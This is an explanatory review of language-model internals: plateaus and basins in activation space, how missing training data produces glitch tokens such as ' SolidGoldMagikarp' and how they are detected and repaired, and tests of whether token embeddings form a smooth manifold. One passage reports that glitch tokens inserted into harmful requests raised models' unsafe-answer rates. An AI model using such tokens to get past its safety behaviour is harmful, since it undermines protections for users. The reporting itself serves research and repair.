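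Heimersheim and Mendel were looking for signs of error correction. According to the common theory of superposition, a model stores far more features (properties of the text, each with its own direction) than it has dimensions. Heimersheim and Mendel assume that GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, stores about 20,000 features, with roughly 100 active at a time. That many directions can't all be at right angles to one another, so the features interfere. If the directions were random and each active feature had a strength of 1, 100 active features would typically produce a false reading of about 0.36 for an absent feature.

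A model could deal with this noise by ignoring feature readings below a threshold. A small random disturbance adds a little to many features but leaves them all below the threshold, so the output hardly changes. A larger disturbance pushes some features over the threshold, and the output changes quickly. This error correction would explain both the plateau and its steep edge.

The plateau alone does not prove superposition, because any model that predicts well and ignores irrelevant variation should be fairly stable around real activations, however it stores its features. Heimersheim and Mendel themselves warned that the result might mean only that GPT-2 behaves strangely when its activations are unlike those from real text.

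They also reported "sensitive directions", meaning that moving one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random vector. This is expected if real differences are concentrated in a few features. This second finding has held up less well. Lee and Heimersheim pointed out a flaw in the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). The direction from an activation x to a target t is t − x, so every step towards the target also removes some of x. The output might change because the model is losing the original information, regardless of the target.

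Lee and Heimersheim therefore took the difference between two activations other than x and added it to x. In tests on about 2 million tokens, differences between two real activations now had, on average, almost the same effect as differences between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report that he was less confident in the sensitive-direction results. The evidence for plateaus held up better, since the output still changed little at first when Lee and Heimersheim moved activations towards imperfect reconstructions of those activations.

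The same objection applies in part to the interpolation method. Halfway from A to B, the mixture contains only half of A, so a steep climb in the curve could reflect the loss of A as well as the addition of B, and the curve doesn't separate the two effects.

### How small corrections add up

A sharp boundary can build up over several layers. For example, suppose a vector is a mixture of A and B, s is the share of B, and each layer replaces s with 3s² − 2s³. This moves the mixture slightly towards whichever share is already larger.

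| Share of B at the start | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.003 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.197 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.803 | 0.972 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.997 | more than 0.999 |

One layer has a slope of 1.5 at the midpoint. Five layers together have a slope of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and ten have a slope of about 58. The function is smooth at every depth, but after a few layers it looks like two flat regions joined by a steep one.

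Real layers are much more complicated, but some of the evidence fits this picture. When Janiak and colleagues inserted the mixture after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, so that fewer layers remained, the curves were smoother but still rose markedly near the middle. Depth may also explain part of the effect of model size, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report a related pattern in five of seven major open-source models, where neighbouring layers systematically counteracted each other's contributions to the residual stream. This is compatible with error correction, but a layer can cancel part of the previous layer's output for other reasons. The finding also does not directly concern boundaries.

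### Basins in newer models

Overlapping groups of researchers have done most of the work on plateaus and stable regions, and Heimersheim co-authored several of the papers. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study by a mostly separate team. It examined Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, among others.

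Finlayson and colleagues moved activations along circles around the origin because straight paths had proved difficult. Far from the origin, the vector is so long that what the layers add hardly depends on its length, and the output becomes little more than the input plus a constant. A circle keeps the length fixed. For each point on the circle, they calculated how quickly the output of a block of layers moved as the angle changed. Where the output moves slowly, the layers are bringing nearby vectors closer together, relative to vectors elsewhere on the circle. The researchers call such an area a basin.

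On circles through two activations from unrelated text, each activation lay in its own basin, with a barrier of higher speed between them. Pairs of artificial vectors generally shared a single basin. The researchers tested whether barrier height could distinguish natural pairs from artificial ones, using 128 new natural pairs. A randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair in roughly 94% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the model.

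This supports the idea of separate regions with steep boundaries, even on paths where the vector's length never changes. In GPT-2, random vectors had no plateau around them, but in the newer models, artificial vectors with realistic statistics also lay in a basin, and the speed at a single point didn't distinguish them from natural ones. The two studies measured different things, since Finlayson and colleagues followed vectors through only a few middle layers, not all the way to the output probabilities.

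Finlayson and colleagues did find signs of correction across layers. Artificial vectors often became shorter as they passed through a layer, while natural activations usually grew. After more layers, the artificial vectors began to grow at close to the natural rate, as if the model had moved them to a more typical region. They attribute this correction mainly to the feed-forward layers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in three different basins, and English had the largest. The researchers added a vector to English activations to make the model continue in Chinese. On general web text, the best fixed strength made the model choose a Chinese token 74.8% of the time. This rose to 77.9% when they chose the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed at the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. Non-Chinese tokens fell from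 8.2% to 6.6%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the position of the basins is related to what the model writes.

Finlayson and colleagues call their work largely exploratory. In some experiments they removed all the preceding text except a beginning-of-sequence marker. They expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different sentences. These cases matter most for small changes to a prompt.

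### Points that no text produces

The mixtures in an interpolation experiment are artificial, and a model may treat them differently from real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested how hard it is to imitate a real activation. They made synthetic activations by recombining directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

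In one test, Giglemiani and colleagues moved real activations towards different targets, 1,000 times for each type, and recorded where the output changed fastest. On average, this happened after a distance of 20.6 for real targets and 26.2 for random ones. For synthetic targets that also copied the angles between the directions in a real activation, it happened after 21.7, close to the real value. These are directions towards a target, so Lee and Heimersheim's objection applies here too. In a second test, they started from the synthetic activations that had looked realistic in the first test and found weaker plateaus than around real ones.

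A point halfway between two activations is much less likely to be realistic, so some of the steepness along the path might reflect how a model handles vectors that never occur in use.

For the house sentence, at least the two ends of the path are states that actual prompts produce. The prompts differ only in their last token, and earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so inserting B into p_A gives exactly the same result as running p_B. In the 1,000 pairs of book passages, however, B comes from one passage while the later layers still attend to the words of the other, so even at α = 1 the model may be in a state that no prompt produces.

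The plateaus suggest that activations from ordinary text tend to lie inside a region, away from its edge. A steep boundary between two prompts is therefore weak evidence that a third prompt lands on it, which is what an attacker would need. The evidence is also limited in scale, since the largest models whose size these studies report have about 8 billion parameters. The evidence that boundaries form during training comes from only two models of the same family, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B.

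## How does missing training data create faulty tokens?

A model may be unable to repeat, spell or explain a glitch token. A shortage of training data is a much better explanation for many of these tokens than for the boundaries between stable regions, which it explains poorly.

### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding such tokens by accident. They were clustering the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token closest to the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (a leading space is part of the token). When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it answered "182".

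They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand it had trouble repeating. ChatGPT also had trouble with 374 of these. They called about 133 of the 374 "truly weird" and the rest "merely confused". The second group often consists of word fragments that rarely stand alone, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty".

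With some of the weird tokens, GPT-3 gave different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where it should always choose the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several tokens had almost equal logits, so that rounding errors changed which one the model chose.

They also offered a partial explanation for the tokens themselves. The vocabulary came from scraped web pages, while the models trained on more carefully selected text. Some strings were common in the web pages but nearly absent from the training text, so the models never learned to process them.

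### How a token can miss out on training

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the combined string to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will later train on similar text.

A string can therefore become a token if it is very common in one unusual place. Willison (2023) suggests that the token " davidjl", which GPT-4 misread as "jndl" or "JDL", comes from the name of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was also a Reddit username. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Rumbelow and Watkins traced other tokens, such as "quickShip" and "inventoryQuantity", to the code of shopping websites.

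One document can be enough to create faulty tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used the published tokenizer data of StarCoder2, a family of code models, to trace several long tokens to a single file that demonstrates the permitted length of variable names in Java.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. It has to build " TheNitrome" before it can build " TheNitromeFan", and it keeps both tokens. If " TheNitrome" appears in the training text only as part of the full username, the tokenizer always uses the longer token, and the shorter one never appears in the model's training data.

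*Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* compared GPT-2's glitch tokens with OpenWebText, a public recreation of the model's training data, and found that most of them were rare. Of 20,610 files, only four contained "catentry" and none contained "EStreamFrame". Most of the other very rare tokens that were tested were also glitch tokens.

However, rarity alone does not account for every glitch token. The glitch token ".[" appeared in 20,604 files, mostly in Wikipedia references. The catalogue's plausible but untested explanation is that GPT-2 learns to ignore tokens that give little information about the text that follows, even if they are common.

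### What training does to an unused vector

Each training step adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction error on a batch of text. In the input embedding table, only the rows for tokens in that batch affect the predictions, so the step corrects only those rows. The row of an absent token changes only through weight decay, which keeps weights small by multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 at every step.

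If the learning rate is r and the weight decay is w, a common version of the algorithm multiplies an unused vector by 1 − rw at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the share of its original length that remains after 100,000 steps is

(1 − 0.0003 × 0.1)^100,000 = 0.99997^100,000 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the effect. If the average rate is half as high, about 22% of the length remains. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its random starting value.

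A token vector that shrinks during training can still reach the first attention step at nearly normal strength. Suppose its coordinates had a typical size of 0.02 at the start of training and 0.001 at the end. In a model such as Qwen2, which adds no position vector, RMSNorm divides them by √(0.001² + 10⁻⁶), or about 0.0014, before that step. This brings their typical size to about 0.7, compared with about 1 for an ordinary token. The vector points in a random direction that no layer has learned to interpret.

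The output table works differently, because every row affects every prediction. The logit of token i is the product uᵢ · h, where uᵢ is the token's output embedding and h is the vector leaving the last layer. If token i is never the right answer, each step of the simplest training algorithm changes its row by

−r pᵢ h

where pᵢ is the probability that the model wrongly gave it. All unused rows therefore drift away from the average h and end up pointing in similar directions. The model learns never to write these tokens.

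Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both input and output, which is called tying the embeddings. The corrections to the output table then also move an absent token's input vector. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* argued that this explains much of the strange clustering in GPT-2. With separate tables, an absent token has an untrained input vector but a thoroughly trained output vector.

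### How to find under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo turned these two effects into a method for detecting under-trained tokens. For models with separate tables, they rank tokens by the length of their input embeddings, and the shortest are the most suspicious. For models with tied tables, they first take the average output embedding u of tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders. They then calculate each token's cosine distance from it:

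distance = 1 − (uᵢ · u) / (|uᵢ| |u|)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. A small distance suggests that token i is also unused.

Both measures are only indirect evidence, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary on the model itself. They used three repetitive prompts that would normally lead a model to produce the token with high probability. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in all three.

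The method was checked on OLMo v1.7 7B because that model's training data is public. The measures correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in training, from unused tokens to the most common ones. The prompting test, run on all 49,575 eligible tokens, confirmed 191 as faulty. Of these, 175 were among the 993 tokens with the shortest input embeddings, a failure rate of 17.6%, compared with 0.03% among the rest.

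This is good evidence that missing data produces the faults. But more than 80% of the most suspicious tokens passed the test, so a token can be rare without failing in this way. Land and Bartolo note that their test is strict and that some tokens that passed can still cause errors in other prompts.

The length of a token's input embedding also does not always indicate whether the token went unused in training. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so its unused vectors did not shrink, and Land and Bartolo had to rely on the output table instead.

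### One tokenizer, different training data

Several of the models that Land and Bartolo examined share a tokenizer but were trained on different text, so we can compare the effects of training data while the vocabulary stays nearly the same.

| Model | Tokenizer | Embedding tables | Confirmed tokens | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | Tied | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | Separate | 200 | 999 |
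| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | Separate | 103 | 999 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | Separate | 14 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | Separate | 178 | 993 |

GPT-J and Phi-2 have more confirmed faulty tokens than GPT-2 XL. Land and Bartolo think this is probably because the data used to train GPT-J and Phi-2 is less similar to the data used to train the tokenizer. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three read it as the same single token. Being in the vocabulary is therefore not enough to make it faulty.

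Tied embeddings may also explain the difference between GPT-2 XL and the other two models, since only GPT-2 XL uses the same table for input and output embeddings. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports that GPT-2 XL was better at repeating strange tokens than GPT-J, a much larger model, and mentions GPT-J's separate tables as a possible reason. Comparing GPT-J with Phi-2 is fairer because both have separate tables. One still has almost twice as many confirmed faulty tokens as the other.

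Pythia and OLMo are the best match because they are similar in size and both have separate tables. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer was built using the Pile, a large public text collection that Pythia also trained on. OLMo trained on different data and has almost 13 times as many confirmed tokens as Pythia.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because Pythia's training program applied weight decay only to weights in use at a given step, while OLMo v1.7's also shrank the embeddings of absent tokens almost to zero. This setting may have caused some of OLMo's additional failures, but Land and Bartolo knew of no systematic tests of its effect in recent language models.

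Differences within model families also suggest that data is not the only factor. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B has 800. Command R has 306 and the larger Command R+ has 75. The models in each pair share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Larger models may learn more from a few examples, but they may also have trained for longer or with different settings. Larger models don't always have fewer confirmed tokens, since Llama 2 70B has 32 and Llama 2 7B has 20.

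Land and Bartolo tested 1,280 tokens in Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model that combines transformer and Mamba layers, and confirmed six as faulty. They also found 1,542 untrained special tokens in its vocabulary. Jamba has few confirmed faulty tokens and still contains attention layers, so this case does not rule out a role for attention. However, the mechanism requires only a table of token vectors and a token that training leaves out, so any architecture with such a table could have the same fault.

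### Giving the model the same text as other tokens

If the fault belongs to one token, the model should do better when it receives the same text as a sequence of other tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models with tokenizers from six families. For example, when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, one model described a game about building forts. When asked about "fort awesome", which consists of ordinary tokens, it correctly described a library of icons.

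The researchers asked each model to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in its vocabulary. They classified a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. For each glitch token, they then searched for ways to divide the same string into tokens that had passed all three. They ranked the possible divisions with a quick estimate, tested up to eight of them and kept the best one if it passed further checks. A program replaces the glitch token with this sequence before the text reaches the model, without changing the characters or the model's weights.

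This repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, and between 80.50% and 91.04% in individual models. The share of the vocabulary that failed at least one task fell from 14.88% to 2.27%.

Most of the faults disappear when the same characters are split into different tokens and passed through the same layers, so these faults must lie in how the model represents the individual token. The input vector may be wrong, or the later layers may never have learned to use it. Replacing the token avoids both problems, so the repair does not distinguish between them.

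Other repairs help to separate these possibilities. Tang and colleagues compared their method with GlitchEdit, which blends a faulty token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. GlitchEdit repaired 58.39% of the tokens, so a better embedding was enough for more than half of them. In models that use the same table for input and output embeddings, however, the edit also changes the output embedding. GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component inside the model, repaired 70.73%, and GlitchProber, which corrects activations as the model runs, repaired 24.63%. Tang and colleagues had to choose the settings for these other methods, so the comparison may favour their own, which performed best.

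The 85% figure also depends on the search. When Tang and colleagues used a fixed rule, such as always undoing the last merge or splitting the string into characters, they repaired only 32% to 45% of the tokens in the three models tested this way. Searching through several divisions gives each token more chances to pass, so to guard against lucky passes, the researchers used different prompts for choosing a division and for the final evaluation. In Qwen3.8-27B, only about 1.7% of the glitch tokens received a replacement that then failed the final evaluation.

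Some of the repairs may have worked only because shorter tokens make spelling and counting easier, whether or not the original token was faulty. But the method also repaired 82.24% of the tokens that the models could not even repeat. Splitting tokens can also cause failures. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules for all glitch tokens, they also broke up many normal tokens. The rule for the fragment "rastructure", for example, is needed to build "Infrastructure". In Llama 3.1 8B, 9.73% of the normal tokens then failed, and the total number of failures rose.

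Tang and colleagues' experiment shows that the faults belong to particular tokens. They did not count how often those tokens occurred in training data, which most of the developers do not publish. The evidence that missing data causes such faults comes from other work, mainly the OLMo token counts.

### The tokens that stayed broken

In Qwen3.8-27B, the method repaired 25,770 of 29,451 glitch tokens. Another 1,473, or 5%, had no usable alternative, because they were single bytes or other short units that cannot be divided further. The experiment does not show what caused these failures. Some may well come from missing data, since Land and Bartolo point out that many vocabularies include byte values that never appear in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the web.

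The remaining 2,208 tokens, or 7.5%, could be divided but stayed broken. For most of them, the best alternative improved the results too little to meet the researchers' threshold. Lowering the threshold to zero raised the overall repair rate from 87.50% to 90.23%, so some of these tokens stayed broken because the threshold was cautious.

Other strings may be difficult however they are divided, for example because they rarely appeared in the training data in any form or because the model is bad at counting characters. An architectural weakness could also contribute, but a failed repair is not evidence of one. Evidence would require a test where the model still fails even though it has good vectors for every part of the string and its training data included comparable strings.

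The benefits extended to more practical tasks but were smaller. Tang and colleagues chose 2,000 glitch tokens at random for each of five models and placed them in questions, sentences to copy and unfinished code. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. They did not report accuracy on similar tasks with normal tokens, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors the glitch tokens caused.

They also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after it. The drop suggests that the tokens caused a large part of the original 23.4%, but the exact share is unknown without results for the same requests with no glitch token.

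### Why estimates of the number differ

Land and Bartolo found that severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Two years later, Tang and colleagues classified 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary and 17.17% of Llama 3.1 8B's as glitch tokens. The two studies counted different things, so the higher percentages do not mean that the problem has become many times worse.

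The table shows how the result for two models changes with the definition. The first row is for Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary size as Llama 3.1 8B.

| What counts as a failure | Llama 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% in repetitive prompts (2024) | 556 (0.4%) | Not tested |
| Failing to repeat the token (2026) | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Failing to repeat or spell it (2026) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
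| Failing to repeat, spell or measure it (2026) | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

For Llama, spelling and counting account for almost half of the 2026 total, but the figure for repetition alone is still about twenty times as high as in 2024. Probably little of the gap is due to Land and Bartolo running their final test on only 2% of the vocabulary. That limited the number of faulty tokens they could find, but when they tested OLMo's whole vocabulary, they confirmed only 0.4% as faulty.

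The higher estimate more likely comes from a harder repetition test. Land and Bartolo's prompts contained many identical examples, and a token failed only if the model gave it almost no chance of appearing. Tang and colleagues asked the model only once to repeat each token and required an exact copy. A model that turns "ignty" into "sovereignty" would fail their test, but it might reproduce the fragment correctly after seeing it many times in a row. Many of the tokens in the higher estimate are probably closer to the "merely confused" group than to " SolidGoldMagikarp".

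### Glitch tokens in newer models

Developers can remove particular glitch tokens by changing the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo confirmed several in Claude 2.1, but the same strings caused no trouble in the Claude 3 models, whose tokenizer appears to be different. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens from their shared vocabulary. GPT-4o's new, larger vocabulary contains new under-trained tokens, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

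The problem continued in later models. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes an exploration of two DeepSeek models, which mistook the token " Nameeee" sometimes for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. GPT-5 has similar faults. Its weights are secret, but OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses the same tokenizer, so researchers can look for suspicious embeddings there and try the tokens on GPT-5. In one such test, GPT-5 repeated the Abkhaz word for "population" as a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The two meanings are close, so the model had probably learned something about the token's meaning but not its spelling.

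The best evidence for 2026 comes from the open-weight models that Tang and colleagues tested, including Gemma 4, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.8. All of them had thousands of glitch tokens by the broad definition. Larger models again had fewer glitch tokens than smaller ones with the same tokenizer. The rate was 12.38% for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.17% for the 8B version.

The evidence is weaker for the newest closed models. Tang and colleagues cite a forum post about strange text from Claude Opus 5 and a user's bug report about GPT-6 repeating a token endlessly. Endless repetition can have other causes, and outsiders can't easily establish that a token is under-trained without access to the weights or the training data.

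Glitch tokens rarely affect results on standard tests. Tang and colleagues checked four common benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming on all ten models. About 1.9% of the test items contained a glitch token. The repair changed the input in 489 cases, but it changed the result in only seven of them. Five answers became correct and two became wrong.

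## Is the space of token embeddings itself irregular?

A glitch token is a single vector in the wrong place. Robinson and colleagues tested whether the vectors in the whole embedding table form a smooth shape. In all four models they tested, some tokens had surroundings that did not look smooth, but not many more than chance would produce. They also predicted that such tokens make a model's answers unstable, but did not measure this.

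### The manifold hypothesis

According to the manifold hypothesis, real data points may have thousands of coordinates but lie close to a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions. A rolled-up poster, similarly, takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. A token embedding in Mistral 7B has 4,096 coordinates. If the hypothesis holds for these embeddings, a few dozen numbers might be enough to locate a token, and the surface would have the same number of dimensions around every token.

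Many methods for analysing data assume that the data come from a smooth surface. UMAP, a popular program for plotting high-dimensional data, fits such a surface to any data, even data that do not come from one. Robinson and colleagues wanted a test that could reject this hypothesis.

### Counting neighbours

Their test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a chosen token. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling r doubles the count. On a flat surface it multiplies the count by four, and in d dimensions by 2ᵈ. The count N therefore grows as

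N(r) ≈ C rᵈ, or log N(r) ≈ log C + d log r

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and its slope d is the local dimension. The table shows invented counts for three tokens.

| Radius | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 640 | 160 | 320 |
| Slope at each step | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 |

For token A, the first slope is log(40/10) / log(2/1) = 2, and it stays at 2, as it would on a smooth surface. Token B could lie in the middle of a long, narrow strip. A small circle around it fits inside the strip, but a larger one extends past both sides and gains new points only along the strip's length. Token C could lie on a thread attached to a sheet, so that only the larger circles reach the sheet.

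A manifold without edges should have a single slope at small radii, so the test rejects the manifold hypothesis for B and C. But the strip around B is smooth, and the test rejects it only because it has edges. To allow for such cases, Robinson and colleagues also tested a weaker assumption, that the tokens form a fiber bundle. This is roughly a smooth surface with the same kind of small-scale spread at every point, like a long line with a little width everywhere. In a fiber bundle, the slope may fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. Token B passes this test and token C fails it.

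The slopes are much steeper in real data. The token "#" in GPT-2 has a slope of about 53, so increasing the radius by 1% takes in about 69% more tokens. Because counts also vary by chance, Robinson and colleagues rejected a hypothesis only if a change in slope was significant at the 0.001 level. Even if the surroundings of every token were smooth, about one token in 1,000 would fail the test.

### Results for four models

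In the table, "irregular" tokens are those that failed the manifold test, and the chance column is 0.001 times the vocabulary size. The paper's preprint lists every token that failed.

| Model | Tokens | Irregular | Expected by chance | Also failed the fiber bundle test | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
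| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The four models have 195 irregular tokens in total, and chance alone would produce about 165. The paper describes its smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing. If that correction covers all the tokens, the chance column does not apply and all 195 rejections stand. But the correction probably doesn't cover all the tokens, because the totals are so close to the chance figures.

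A stricter rule divides a significance level of 0.05 by the number of tokens, which gives a threshold of about one in a million for GPT-2. Seven of the 195 tokens have p-values below the equivalent threshold for their model. They are "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral and "psychotic" in Pythia. Every model still has at least one token whose surroundings are unlikely to be smooth at the scale of the test. Only "Xan" also fails the fiber bundle test by this rule. Apart from these seven, most of the tokens on the lists may be there by chance.

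The variation in local dimension is better evidence against a single smooth surface because it does not depend on a cut-off. At the smaller radii, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have a local dimension of 20 or less, and another quarter have 531 or more. On a poster about the work, Robinson and colleagues link different parts of this range to different kinds of token, such as numbers and months, single English words, and word fragments.

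The highest of these dimensions are hard to measure because their estimates depend on tiny differences in distance. If the slope around a token stayed at 389, increasing the radius by 3% would take the number of tokens within it from one to the entire vocabulary. In Llemma, the median and both quartiles are exactly 4,096, the number of coordinates, which may be the highest value the method allows.

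### Which tokens are irregular?

Robinson and colleagues describe GPT-2's irregular tokens as ones that can only begin a word, and Pythia's as nearly all word fragments or short strings with little meaning. They describe Llemma's and Mistral's as a mixture of the two.

Their own lists only partly support this. Of the 68 tokens listed for GPT-2, 45 can only begin a word, but such tokens are common in GPT-2's vocabulary anyway. More than half of the 54 tokens listed for Pythia are whole words, including "Hebrew", "Austria" and "chairman".

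They also suggest that some irregularities reflect words with several meanings. The embedding of such a word might lie where two otherwise separate regions meet. "Affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb, both fail the fiber bundle test, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which can refer to clothes or money. If this explanation is right, these irregularities come from the language and not from a fault in the model. But many English words have more than one meaning, and "laughable" and "Malaysian" also fail the test. Convincing evidence would have to show that words with several meanings fail more often than others.

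Llemma and Mistral are useful to compare because, according to Robinson and colleagues, they have identical sets of tokens. No recognisable token appears on both models' lists, but this is weak evidence of a difference, since two random lists of this length would rarely overlap either. The median local dimensions differ much more clearly, at 4,096 and 48 for the smaller radii. The models share a vocabulary and a vector length, so this gap probably comes from training. Training includes the random starting values and settings such as weight decay as well as the text, so the comparison does not show that missing data is responsible.

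### What a failed test can mean

The token embeddings in a vocabulary are a finite set of points. Any such set is a zero-dimensional manifold, and some smooth curve also passes through all of its points. The hypothesis is therefore about an imagined continuous space from which the tokens are sampled, and it can be false only if there is a limit on how tightly that space can bend.

Robinson and colleagues set this limit using the reach, which is the largest distance from the surface within which every point has only one nearest point on the surface. A circle with a radius of 2 has a reach of 2, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. The reach is small where a surface bends sharply or passes close to itself. On the rolled-up poster, a ball wider than the gap between two layers includes points from the next layer, so the count suddenly grows faster even though the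 poster is smooth everywhere.

The test is valid only at radii below the reach, which is hard to estimate from data. Robinson and colleagues chose a value by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller, a rejection may indicate high curvature rather than a singularity. The test also doesn't identify the type of singularity.

They looked for particular kinds of irregularity in a three-dimensional projection of part of Mistral's embedding space. The tokens "ember" and "P" seemed to sit at sharp points, and ":" and "ly" at places where the space narrows between two wider parts. Of these four, only "ember" is on the list of irregular tokens. Reducing 4,096 dimensions to three can also create such shapes, just as a smoothly bent wire can cast a shadow with a sharp point.

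Uneven spacing could also cause a rejection, because the method treats the tokens as an even sample of the underlying surface. A dense cluster at some distance from a token would also make the count rise faster, even on a flat surface.

Researchers have responded to these results differently. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) still assumes a smooth manifold containing all the token embeddings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts that a single smooth surface often fits badly, and assumes only that each sufficiently small neighbourhood is close to a smooth surface. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), which uses latent space to decide what a model should practise next, also avoids assuming a smooth manifold and divides the space into locally coherent regions. The assumption that small neighbourhoods are nearly smooth is compatible with a space made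 of pieces with different dimensions, but it can fail where the pieces meet.

### Do singularities carry over to the output?

Robinson and colleagues give two mathematical arguments that later layers will not generally smooth out a singularity in the embedding table, even though those layers process each token in context.

The first concerns the length of the prompt. Let T be the space of single tokens, so that Tʷ is the space of prompts with w tokens. According to their lemma, if T is not a manifold, then Tʷ⁻¹ and Tʷ cannot both be manifolds. So if lengthening a prompt removed the singularities, adding one more token would bring them back.

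The lemma needs an extra assumption about smoothness. Bing's dogbone space, for example, is not a manifold, but its product with a line is. The conclusion does hold for simple singularities, such as the point where two lines cross.

The other argument is a theorem about the output. Suppose the tokens lie in a manifold of dimension d, each vector has ℓ coordinates, the context window holds w tokens, and someone collects m tokens of the model's response. If

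m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w,

then a generic transformer, meaning almost any transformer in a precise mathematical sense, carries the shape of Tʷ over into its output, including any singularities. In other words, the response must be long enough to preserve the shape of the prompt space, but no longer than the context window. Such an m generally exists if d is less than half of ℓ.

Robinson and colleagues find that Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions when they use the median dimension at the smaller radii. Mistral needs 97 tokens of output and Pythia needs 217, and the paper lists a context window of 4,096 for both. GPT-2 narrowly fails because it would need 1,038 tokens and its window holds 1,024. Llemma would need 8,193, about twice its window. All four models meet the conditions with the much lower dimensions measured at larger radii.

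The median is a questionable choice because a manifold that contains every token needs at least as many dimensions as its highest-dimensional neighbourhood. Mistral and Pythia would still qualify if their upper quartiles, 220 and 235, were used instead, but the estimates above those quartiles could change the result.

Where the theorem applies, the transformer embeds the prompt space in the output space. An embedding is continuous, so a singularity can carry over to the output without causing an abrupt change there. Similarly, if two crossing lines are drawn on a rubber sheet and the sheet is stretched, the lines still cross and nearby points stay near each other. This agrees with the earlier result that a dense transformer is continuous. The theorem does not establish how steeply the output changes near a singularity.

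### A prediction without a measurement

In the abstract of the published paper, Robinson and colleagues write that a response to a prompt with an irregular token "will likely exhibit less stability" than a response to an equivalent prompt without one. On the poster, they write more cautiously that irregular tokens "may result in instabilities". Both statements are predictions, because the researchers tested the embedding tables and left the variability of responses to future experiments.

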